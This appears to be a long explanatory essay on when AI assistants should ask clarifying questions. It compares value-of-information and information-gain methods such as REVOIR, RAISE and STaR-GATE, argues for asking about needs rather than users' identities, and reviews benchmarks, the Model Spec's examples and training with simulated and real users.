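Many systems choose questions by *information gain*, the amount by which a reply is expected to reduce uncertainty, measured as *entropy*, the average surprisal over all the possibilities. With odds of 70 to 30, the choice between a suit and a dress has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and a clear reply removes all of it. Suppose the assistant also doesn't know whether the user is a friend of the bride or of the groom and considers the two equally likely. Asking about that would gain a full bit, so a system that uses information gain would choose this question even if the reply made no difference to the outfit, in which case the question's value of information would be zero.

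Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers may reveal more about the user, but only a question like "When do you have to arrive?" helps the agent choose.

Systems that use information gain differ in which uncertainty they measure. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer the request, groups answers with the same meaning and measures the entropy of the groups. It repeats this after a simulated reply to each candidate question and picks the question that reduces the entropy most. This should avoid the airline mistake, because a reply that leaves the answers unchanged doesn't reduce the entropy. But entropy doesn't reflect how much a mistake matters, so the choice between a navy and a black suit can count as much as the choice between a suit and a dress.

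*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a related measure to train agents. The reward is the change in the log probability the model gives to the user's true goal after the user replies. In the wedding example, the reward for a clear reply would be 1.74 bits if the user wanted a dress and 0.51 bits if the user wanted a suit. The reward in a single conversation is therefore larger when the user is less typical, but it still doesn't measure how much the better answer helps the user.

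### How REVOIR decides

The most thorough test of the value-of-information rule in language models so far comes from Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training. It prompts an existing model to carry out each part of the calculation. For ambiguous factual questions, it works as follows:

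1. The model lists five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives probabilities.
2. It drafts the answer it would give now, rates the draft against each of the five meanings and averages the ratings by probability. This is the value of acting.
3. It writes five candidate questions. For each question it simulates five replies, one from a user with each meaning.
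4. After each simulated reply it updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates it. The average rating is the value of acting after the reply.
5. It subtracts the costs and asks the best question only if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

The penalty depends on the number of words. In the main tests, there was no penalty for the assistant's message up to 100 words or the user's up to 50. Beyond that, the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit. A designer can change these limits, but the penalty would still depend only on length. The question "What is your diagnosis?" would carry no penalty, even if the user didn't want to answer it.

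When users can correct the assistant, REVOIR adds the benefit of a possible correction to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely meaning. In the wedding example, this is 0.3, which is also the chance that the guess is wrong.

### Cooking breakfast for simulated users

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in which an assistant makes breakfast in a text-based kitchen without knowing what the user likes. Each of the 16 simulated users has about 14 preferences, such as oat milk instead of dairy or drinks before food, and five or six of these apply to a typical task. A language model that knows the user's preferences answers the assistant's questions, and small programs check which preferences the meal satisfied.

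REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 43% to 44% for a model that Patel and colleagues fine-tuned to ask questions. REVOIR asked about two questions per task, roughly a fifth as many as the fine-tuned model. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows results for users who had not appeared in the training data or in REVOIR's examples.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
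|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained model, free to ask | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

Asking more questions was not enough. The model that asked before every action wasted some of its 22 questions on things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. However, the difference in the number of questions somewhat overstates REVOIR's advantage, because Patel and colleagues did not penalize their model for asking.

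REVOIR's results don't come only from its decision rule. The best version kept a separate probability for each preference, such as oat milk or toast without butter. When REVOIR compared complete sets of preferences and had no examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of new users' preferences, much like the untrained model. Giving the best version other users' preferences raised its score from 49.5% to 56.0% without more questions, so some of the improvement came from better guesses about what people tend to like. The averages don't show whether users with unusual tastes gained as much as the rest.

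### Ambiguous questions, corrections and reasoning effort

The researchers also tested REVOIR on *CondAmbigQA* (2025), a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions in which each possible meaning has its own condition and answer. For example, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" has one answer for the 1947 film and another for the 1994 remake. The simulated user's question had one intended meaning, and a language model graded the final answer from 0 to 1.

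The gains were smaller here. Without corrections, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.495 when it answered directly and 0.537 with REVOIR, which asked roughly two questions. With looser word limits, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions and reached 0.553. A version of REVOIR that maximized information gain asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.540. A model that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619, so there was limited room for improvement.

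REVOIR asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct wrong answers. With the loosest word limits, it went from 5.6 questions per conversation to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections, and scored slightly higher. With the tightest limits, it went from 1.9 questions to 1.0, but questions and corrections together came to 2.2. The information-gain version asked about as many questions as before and also needed corrections.

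More reasoning did not lead models to ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort with a standard prompt that let it choose between asking and answering. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose an answer and did little to check whether they had understood the request. These were small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

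Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better when it reasoned and then answered directly than with any method that asked questions, apparently because it listed the answers for several meanings at once. For the question about Santa, it named actors from five productions. The grading did not penalize length, so it favoured this approach more than a hurried user would. Still, the result supports the wedding calculation, in which describing both outfits was better than asking when the penalty for asking was more than 2.

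### Simulated users and looking one step ahead

All these results come from simulated users. As a check, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people from a university to read logged conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where it had rejected the answer. Real users might make fewer corrections than the experiments suggest, which would make guessing look better. However, some of the answers people accepted did not match what the user was supposed to have meant. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user answered one question in five with something like "Just go with your best guess." None of these experiments tested how people react to a question they find intrusive.

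REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, because it assumes it will act right after the next reply. Suppose the best outfit depends on both the dress code and what the guest already owns, and neither fact alone would change the advice. REVOIR would value each question at zero and ask neither, even if the two replies together would lead to a much better recommendation.

In longer tasks, the value of a question also depends on when it is asked. A question about arrival times is much more useful before an agent books a flight than afterwards. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that earlier frameworks for valuing questions all imply this effect, but none had measured it. It also cites experiments from 2004 in which how well people did their tasks depended on when they were interrupted. A question can therefore be more disruptive at some points in a conversation than at others.

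## Asking about identity or asking about the need

An assistant can ask the wedding guest "Are you a man or a woman?" or "Would you rather wear a suit or a dress?" The calculations so far assumed that it asked about the outfit. Asking about gender also improves the advice, but by less, and it works poorly for people whom stereotypes fit badly.

### Why the need makes identity redundant

Suppose 75% of the people who ask are men, 90% of the men want a suit and 90% of the women want a dress. Overall, 70% want a suit, as before. Advice is again worth 10 if it fits and 2 if it doesn't, and asking reduces that value by c. The example leaves out non-binary users, whom a choice between "man" and "woman" would serve even worse.

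| User | Share | Recommend a suit | Ask about gender | Ask "suit or dress?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man who wants a suit | 67.5% | 10 | 10 − c | 10 − c |
| Man who wants a dress | 7.5% | 2 | 2 − c | 10 − c |
| Woman who wants a dress | 22.5% | 2 | 10 − c | 10 − c |
| Woman who wants a suit | 2.5% | 10 | 2 − c | 10 − c |
| Average | | 7.6 | 9.2 − c | 10 − c |

The identity question is worth asking if c, the burden on the user, is below 1.6, and the need question is worth asking if c is below 2.4. An assistant should prefer the identity question only if its c is at least 0.8 lower.

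After the identity question, the atypical tenth of each group still gets the wrong advice. Women who want a suit would have got the right advice if the assistant had guessed, but once they truthfully say they are women, it recommends a dress. If being stereotyped adds a harm h, the identity question yields 9.2 − 0.1h − c on average, while the need question still yields 10 − c.

The value-of-information formula explains the difference. U(θ, a), the value of an answer, depends only on what the user wants and on the answer. Gender matters only because it makes one wish more likely than the other, so once the user has said "a dress", it has nothing left to predict. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. If A is the best answer, N the need and G the identity, then

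P(A | N, G) = P(A | N)

The equation means that the same answer is best for everyone with the same need, whatever group they belong to. In other words, the need *screens off* identity from the answer. Identity can still be informative while the assistant doesn't know the need. The equation holds only if N includes every need that affects the answer. For example, a man and a woman who both want a suit may need different cuts, so N must include their measurements, which the assistant can ask for.

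The best argument for asking about identity is that asking about every need takes more questions. Suppose the guest wants advice on ten separate matters, such as the outfit, the shoes and the gift, and gender predicts each preference for 90% of people. If each matter is scored like the outfit, one identity question yields 92 − c in total and ten need questions yield 100 − 10c, so the identity question is better on average if c is above about 0.9. But if each person's departures from the typical pattern are unrelated to one another, only about 35% of users asked the identity question (0.9 to the power of 10) get ten answers that all fit, and the other 65% get at least one stereotype error.

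### How much demographics predict

Real preferences rarely follow identity as closely as in this example, where the correlation between gender and wanting a suit is 0.76. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports how well age, gender, education, household income and left-right political position together predict answers to 42 questions in the European Social Survey. Within countries, the median correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.21, so the five traits explained about 4% of the variation. The highest was 0.47, for how people felt about their household income, which was itself one of the predictors.

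With a correlation of that size, an identity question can be worthless. If 75% of men and 55% of women wanted a suit, 70% of all users would still want one, but the correlation would be 0.19. The assistant should then recommend a suit to both men and women, so asking about gender would never change its advice. The need question would still be worth 2.4. A weak correlation can help when two answers are almost equally likely to be right, because a little evidence can then change the choice. Wedding clothes are probably also more gendered than most survey answers.

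A person's values usually predict more than demographic labels do. Values are less specific than a budget or an allergy, but they are more closely related to the user's decision than age or gender is. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that written descriptions of people's values contained more usable information about their ratings than their demographics did. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), an experiment with 529 people, found that concern for the environment predicted how satisfied participants were with their choices, while age, gender and ethnicity had only scattered effects.

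*ExpertIVS* (2026) comes closest to testing whether knowing someone's identity adds anything once their values are known. Language models predicted individual people's answers to the World Values Survey from descriptions of those people's values. Removing demographic details lowered average accuracy across 12 countries only from 90.78% to 90.54%. However, accuracy this high suggests that the descriptions already contained much of what the models had to predict, which left little for demographics to add.

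How closely a fact relates to the question also matters. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, predicted how members of a Reddit forum would judge other people's behaviour in everyday disputes. With five of a member's earlier comments on similar subjects, their model was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 67.1% for five random comments. With thirty similar comments, accuracy fell to 68.8%. About 70% of verdicts favoured the person who had described the dispute, so even the best result was hardly better than always predicting that verdict.

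Demographics may matter more than these results suggest. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found that combinations of traits contributed substantially to explaining why people rate the same text differently, although earlier work with single traits had found no improvement. But an assistant would have to ask several identity questions to learn such a combination, losing the advantage of asking only one.

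The assistant must also know what an identity implies. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared how 23 open models and 971 people from different demographic groups rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. The models rated the texts with and without an instruction to judge as a member of a particular group. Without the instruction, their ratings best matched those of White, college-educated people.

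Models trained to follow instructions, as assistants are, often exaggerated or invented group differences when told to judge as a member of a group. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found Reddit comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but telling the models to judge as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, yet telling the models to judge as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found emails less polite than average, but telling the models to judge as an Asian person raised their politeness ratings. For offensiveness, the models matched Black, Asian and female raters less well when given the rater's identity than when given none. Larger models were no better than smaller ones at using the identity.

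The models were predicting a group's ratings, not advising a user, so similar errors in advice are plausible but unproven. If they occur, the 9.2 in the wedding example is too high, because that figure depends on the assistant knowing exactly what men and women want.

### When identity is the deciding fact

Sometimes asking what users need cannot replace asking who they are, because a rule or another person treats people according to their group. A pension may depend on age, a scholarship on gender and a visa on nationality. A couple planning a holiday may need to know whether a country punishes same-sex relationships. In such cases, two people who want the same thing need different answers. The assistant can still limit its question to what the rule requires. "Are you 65 or older?" is enough for a discount that starts at that age. For someone with a job offer, "Does your visa allow you to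 work?" is more useful than a question about nationality.

Pronouns are another example. An assistant writing a speaker's biography for a conference has to know which pronouns to use, unless it avoids them. It can ask "Which pronouns should I use?" If it asked about the speaker's gender instead, it would have to infer the pronouns from the answer.

In other cases, the answer depends on something that identity does not reliably indicate. Whether someone needs cervical screening depends on whether they have a cervix, their age and their medical history, although screening is usually described as a service for women. An assistant that asks only about gender may fail to tell a trans man about a test he needs, and may recommend the test to a woman who no longer has a cervix. "Do you have a cervix?" is a better question, but some people who have had a hysterectomy may not know whether the surgeon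 removed their cervix. The assistant should explain the term and offer "I'm not sure" as an answer.

Users can't always name their needs. Someone who has never been to a formal wedding may not know what "black tie" means or what they would feel comfortable wearing. In the study of high-stakes advice described below, one question is how to know whether drinking is becoming a problem "if it feels normal to me". The assistant can ask this person how much they drink, how often, and whether they have tried to stop. Asking whether they need help to drink less isn't useful, because that is what they want to find out. Likewise, the wedding guest can copy out the dress code and describe an outfit they have enjoyed wearing. If such questions fail, the user's identity may help the assistant choose a starting point, but that starting point is only a guess.

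Some people, including some participants in Wang and colleagues' survey, want advice that reflects their background. The assistant can treat that wish as a need and ask, "Are there any family, cultural or religious traditions you'd like your outfit to follow?" One guest can then ask for a sari, and another of the same background can ask for a suit. If the assistant asked about their ethnicity instead, it would still have to guess what each of them wanted to wear.

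### Facts that make advice safer

Financial or medical advice can harm people when the assistant doesn't know their circumstances. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now superseded, on six questions in each of eight areas of health and finance. People with professional experience in these fields invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might be in debt, chronically ill and isolated. Another model, o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without seeing the user's profile and once with it.

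Without the user's profile, the judge rated the answers at about 5, or "safe". With the profile, its rating of the same answers fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users, and stayed at 5 or rose to 6 for users with low vulnerability. A safety test that ignores the user can therefore miss a serious risk.

However, the size of this gap is uncertain. When the judge rated with profiles, its instructions allowed it to take off a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for those with low vulnerability. This adjustment could account for up to half of the two-point drop. Kempermann and colleagues also didn't check the judge's ratings against those of human experts.

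They then tested whether users could close the gap by volunteering information. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. Professionals had ranked the facts by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models had ranked them for each area by how likely they would be to mention each one. With five facts, the rating for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but was still about a point lower than when the judge didn't see the profile.

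The researchers' choice of ranking made no significant difference, because the lists were so similar. For health questions, the lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts. Users therefore seem to have a good idea of what matters, though what they say they would disclose may differ from what they type. In the study's example about debt, professionals ranked income, debt, savings, family situation and health as the five most relevant facts. The profile also contained age, gender, religion and ethnicity, but none of these was in the top five.

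The remaining gap may exist because the five facts left out something important, or because the models failed to use what they were told. The experiment can't tell which is true because no model received the full profile. The models also couldn't ask follow-up questions.

Evidence from real conversations suggests that much of the problem is assistants failing to use facts they already have. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected chat histories from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They adapted the same rating method and gave the judge the health-related facts that users had revealed in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk were then rated high-risk for the person asking. In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the user had usually already told ChatGPT the relevant facts, such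 as having an ulcer or having had surgery. ChatGPT would not have needed to ask another question if it had used that information.

The study also found a link with age that fits the screening-off argument. When the judge was given the users' circumstances, conversations with people aged 36 or over were 1.46 times as likely to move from low to high risk as conversations with people aged 18 to 25. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to the chronic conditions, medications and distress that older users had mentioned. If they are right, an assistant should ask about these rather than about age. However, they didn't test whether the link with age disappears among people who are alike in these respects.

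One missing fact can make advice dangerous. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on questions about photographs, gives the example of a dietary recommendation that is reasonable unless the user has a nut allergy. The assistant needs to ask "Do you have any food allergies?" because it can't infer the answer from the user's age, gender or ethnicity.

### PENGUIN and RAISE

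An assistant that can ask only a few questions has to choose which facts to ask for. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced PENGUIN, a test with 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, money and relationships. Half came from Reddit posts and half were synthetic. Each user had a profile of up to ten facts: age, gender, marital status, profession, economic status, education, physical health, mental health, history of self-harm and current emotion. GPT-4o rated six models' answers from 1 to 5 for attention to risk, empathy and fit with the user. The models averaged 2.79 when given only the question and 4.00 when also given the profile.

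The researchers then revealed one fact at a time in 1,000 scenarios. Emotion, mental health and history of self-harm improved the scores most. The scoring favoured this result, since a third of each score measured empathy, and it is hard to respond to an emotion that nobody has mentioned. The scenarios also exaggerate the general value of context, because GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions to look harmless on their own but risky given the profile. Some Reddit profiles also contain guesses, because the model that extracted the facts was told to infer any that a post didn't state.

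"Have you been diagnosed with depression?" is an identity question. People with the same diagnosis can be in very different states, and someone in danger may have no diagnosis. Asking "Are you having thoughts of hurting yourself?" is a more direct way to learn what should change the answer, though it is much more sensitive than asking about clothes.

The most useful facts varied from user to user. For each of 50 scenarios, Wu and colleagues tried revealing each of the 120 possible combinations of three facts. Revealing the best combination for each scenario scored higher than always revealing the three facts that had done best overall. Some of that advantage was probably luck, because the highest of 120 imperfect ratings tends to be too high, but a fixed questionnaire clearly isn't ideal for everyone.

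Their agent, RAISE, therefore chooses its questions case by case. A slow search is done in advance. For each stored request, a program tries different sequences of up to five facts about the user, has GPT-4o rate the resulting answers, and saves the best sequence. When a real request arrives, RAISE finds similar stored requests and shows their sequences to the model as examples. The model then requests one fact at a time, rating from 0 to 5 after each how complete its knowledge of the user is, until it judges that it knows enough to answer safely.

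Across the six models, the average score was 2.86 without questions. It rose to 3.56 when the models could ask questions but had no saved sequences, and to 3.77 with the full system, which asked an average of 2.7 questions. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the models ask questions. The saved sequences raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 3.55 to 4.06 but made almost no difference to DeepSeek 7B.

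RAISE treats all ten facts as equally hard to request, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A user may not mind giving their profession but may stop the conversation when asked about self-harm. The simulated users always supplied the requested fact, so the scores don't reflect this risk.

*iPrefBench* (2026), a test for assistants that operate a user's phone, discourages unnecessary questions more directly. An assistant gets credit for a question only if the answer gives a required detail that the assistant couldn't have inferred. Irrelevant and repeated questions lower its score. If a user wants to buy a game controller, the assistant needs to know which console they own, but asking about their gender would count against it.

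### Wording the question

A well-chosen question can still get a poor answer if its wording excludes some users. "Would you rather wear a suit or a dress?" is quick to answer and helps people who haven't thought about the options, but it leaves out kilts, saris and jumpsuits. "What would you like to wear?" allows any answer but requires more effort and may produce "I don't know, that's why I'm asking." The assistant can combine the two by asking, "Would you like a suit, a dress or something else?" None of the experiments above compared different wordings, so this suggestion is based on reasoning alone.

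Lists cause more trouble when they describe people. *PersonaTwin* (2025), a study that simulated people from their personal details, used a list for race that included "Multiracial or Biracial", "Other" and "Prefer not to answer". Its list for sex offered only "Male" and "Female". Someone who fits neither option would have to give a wrong answer, which an assistant would then treat as fact. Choosing "Other" avoids the false answer but gives the assistant almost no information.

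When an assistant needs to know an identity, it can let users describe themselves by asking an open question such as "How would you describe your gender?" Open questions suit a chat better than a printed form because a language model can interpret replies that fit no category. But if a scholarship is open only to applicants who are legally registered as women, the assistant should ask about legal registration, since a self-description might not match it.

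Users also need a way to decline. A "prefer not to say" option works best when the assistant explains what it will do instead, such as "If you'd rather not say, I can list the rules for each age group." Otherwise, users may feel they have to answer to get any help. Alternatives are easier to offer when the assistant asks about the need rather than the user's identity. A guest who doesn't want to discuss a budget can still get outfits at several prices without revealing anything about their income.

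## How often models ask, and how they are trained to ask

Developers influence how often their models ask clarifying questions by publishing rules for the models' behaviour and by training them. Training doesn't always produce the behaviour the rules describe.

### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should understand what people intend as well as their specific instructions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, summarizes the new guidance on ambiguous requests, under which the model should cover the possible meanings in one answer if it can, ask for clarification as needed, and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) says that the model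 should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be expensive.

This is close to OpenAI's earlier position. The February 2025 version of its Model Spec included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (thezvi, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). Guidelines are the weakest of OpenAI's rules, and a user's history or other context can override them without an explicit instruction (OpenAI, 2025).

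The new version also gives examples of when to ask. The examples in the table come from thezvi, KIberblick, Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

| Situation | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| The user orders pad thai, and an old email mentions their severe peanut allergy | Mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order |
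| The user once asked for help to avoid impulsive orders of sweets and now wants a chocolate cake | Ask once, then order it if the user confirms |
| The same user orders cupcakes for their child's class | Order without asking |
| The model pays a supplier's bills automatically, and the supplier's bank details change | Ask before paying |
| The user wants a marketing plan for restaurants named in earlier chats | Use the names without asking again |
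| The user is comparing job offers and once said that predictable hours matter | Use this priority, show that it is an assumption and let the user correct it |

Most of these examples fit the value-of-information rule. An allergic reaction or a payment to a fraudster would be far worse than a short question, while the child's classmates are an obvious reason for the cupcakes. But thezvi objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A request for wedding clothes from someone who has talked about designing dresses would be harder, because the mistake is less serious and the evidence is weaker.

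Other rules concern what the model believes about its user. According to KIberblick, the model should distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred, and inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. In an example quoted by thezvi, a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give both sides' arguments, because stating a political identity isn't a request for slanted news. This rule addresses a stereotype error that a question would not prevent, since the user has already stated their identity.

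The Model Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully follow the spec.

### How often models ask

HumanAgencyBench includes 500 open-ended requests that lack crucial information, to test whether a model asks clarifying questions. GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidates and rated their quality. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups of similar requests and used the most central request from each group. Another model, o3, graded each reply by starting at 10 points and deducting points for specified faults. For example, a reply lost 4 points if its questions missed the most critical unknown fact.

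The average score across 25 models was 24.2%. Twelve of the older models scored below 10%, so they almost never asked. The four newest, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. All of these models are now old, but the results show that frequent guessing is not inherent to language models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, was an exception among the older models, scoring 66.9%. Its score fell after almost any addition to the request, such as an instruction to act as a helpful assistant or to keep the answer short. A model that asks in a test may therefore stop asking in a product whose developer has added such instructions. However, Sturgeon and colleagues did not see the same sensitivity in other models or behaviours.

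A high score doesn't prove that a model asks at the right times. Every request in the benchmark lacks something crucial, so a model that always asked a sensible question would score well, even if it annoyed people whose requests were complete. The benchmark also covers only one reply, so it can't measure whether the model uses the user's answer. Sturgeon and colleagues, who assume that asking is generally better, warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

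The grading is also somewhat subjective. In a check on all six behaviours in the benchmark, 468 people assessed 900 replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32.

Agents that carry out long tasks also differ in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a paper by researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested three models on office tasks in a simulated company, with some information missing and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, over 100 sessions each.

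The paper labels GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but 52% isn't obviously too much when information is missing from every task. The label would be fair if many of the questions were unnecessary, which is possible because an agent could complete some of the tasks without the missing information. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude, but the models also differ in other abilities, so we can't tell from these figures whether its questions helped.

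### Why rating single replies discourages questions

Developers commonly train assistants on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, which may explain why so many models learned to guess. A rater who sees only the next reply may prefer a page about suits to the question "Would you rather wear a suit or a dress?" because the question contains no advice. The rater may not know that the guest wanted a dress.

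In the wedding example, the question was worth asking only because it led to the right advice in the next turn. A rater who never sees that turn can't credit the question for that advice. Training on such ratings would teach a model to answer immediately, even when a question would hardly bother the user. The model would also learn little about which questions are useful, since raters would score both good and bad questions below an immediate answer.

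The explanation is plausible but hard for outsiders to test, because developers rarely reveal enough about how they train their models. It also can't be the only factor, since models may fail to notice that information is missing. The tests of REVOIR showed that more reasoning doesn't necessarily make them ask more often.

### Rewarding what happens after the question

If judging single replies is the problem, developers can instead judge a question by the conversation that follows it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier methods that do this with simulated users.

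Zhang, Knox and Choi start with an ambiguous request and simulate users who mean different things by it. Each simulated user answers a candidate question, and the model then tries to give the answer that user wanted. Training favours the questions that best help the model recover the different meanings. For the wedding request, one simulated guest would want a suit and another a dress. Training would favour "Suit or dress?" over "Is the wedding in June?" because only the first question would help the model give each guest the right advice.

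STaR-GATE, a method from 2024, extends this to conversations with several questions. A model called the "oracle", which has the information the assistant lacks, first writes a good answer. The assistant then questions a simulated user in several separate conversations. After each one, the researchers calculate how likely the assistant is to produce the oracle's answer. They then train the assistant on the conversations that made that answer most likely.

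CollabLLM also simulates how a conversation might continue, but its reward combines task success, efficiency and engagement. Rewarding efficiency should discourage long strings of questions. Rewarding engagement is riskier, because a conversation can hold someone's attention without improving the answer. The researchers also tested it with real people on open-ended writing tasks.

All three methods depend on simulated users because training requires far more conversations than volunteers could provide. A model may therefore learn to ask questions that work on another language model but confuse or tire a person.

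### Training a model to recover hidden details

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model on simulated conversations and then tested it with real people. They chose image generation, where requests are nearly always incomplete. Someone who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast could specify the food or the wood of the table. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

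The training used detailed descriptions of photographs and worked as follows:

1. A language model splits a description into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?"
2. The program hides between 1 and 15 details, choosing important ones more often, and a model rewrites the rest as a natural request.
3. The assistant, the small open model Qwen3-8B, sees only this request. It asks one question for each hidden detail, though it isn't told how many there are.
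4. A simulated user who has the full description answers each question without volunteering anything else.
5. The assistant writes a new description for the image generator, and another model checks which hidden details it contains.

The assistant's reward is the share of hidden details that it recovers:

u_rec = hidden details recovered ÷ hidden details

In each round of training, the assistant has 32 conversations about each of eight requests. The program subtracts a request's average reward from the reward of each conversation about it. If the average is 0.4, a conversation that recovers 60% of the details gets +0.2 and one that recovers 30% gets −0.1. The program then adjusts the model to make the better conversations more likely. A detail that the assistant can guess from the request tends to appear in all 32 conversations, so it raises the average and earns little credit, while questions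 that bring out details it couldn't guess earn more.

Unlike REVOIR, which looks only one step ahead, this method can give credit to two questions whose replies are useful only together, because the reward comes at the end of the conversation. Pranav M R and colleagues show that the reward approximates the total value of information. If each question is worth the value after the reply minus the value before it, adding up these differences cancels the intermediate values and leaves the final value minus the value of the original request. The assistant can't change the value of the original request, so it can increase the total only by improving the final description.

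The approximation is good only if the details reflect what the user cares about. The reward weights all details equally, so the table counts as much as the breakfast, whatever the picture is for. Weighting the scores by each detail's importance gave almost the same results, but a language model chose the weights without knowing what any real user wanted.

### Results with simulated users

The table shows the share of hidden details recovered from 78 new descriptions when the simulated user answered every question.

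| Assistant | No questions | One question per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained | 13.6% | 78.2% |

Without questions, training made no difference, so the improvement didn't come from better guesses. Even when forced to ask, the untrained model learned little (27.7%), so persuading a model to ask more often would not be enough.

The researchers also trained a version on impatient users, who could stop answering at any point. In the simulation, the probability that a user answers at most b of B questions is (b/B)^1.5, so with ten questions, about 35% of users answer five or fewer. This training should have taught the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first, but it brought no clear benefit. In tests with impatient users, the version trained on them recovered 65.9% of the details, and the version trained on patient users recovered 69.1%.

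Neither version learned when to stop. When they could choose how many questions to ask, both usually asked fewer than there were hidden details and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average. This is unsurprising, because the number of questions during training was fixed or depended on the user's patience. The assistants learned what to ask, but they were never rewarded for deciding well whether to ask at all.

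Training also made the questions 22 to 37 words longer and the answers 7 to 10 words longer, so some of the improvement may come from asking more in each question. In conversations where the assistant decided when to stop, the advantage of training shrank from 45–58 percentage points to 6–17 after the researchers accounted for the number of questions and the length of the exchanges.

### The study with real users

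In the study with real users, 76 people tried to recreate photographs. Each completed six rounds, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, in random order. In each round, they looked at a photograph, wrote a request, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. The assistant then wrote a description, and an image generator produced one picture from it.

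| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Text generated by the model, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 5,563 | 2,698 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The similarity score compares numerical representations of two images and has a maximum of 1. The gain is the difference in score between a picture made from the person's first request and one made after the questions. It was almost twice as large with the trained assistant, even though people answered about two fewer questions. The advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions. There was no significant difference when they answered one or none, which again suggests that the questions were responsible for the advantage.

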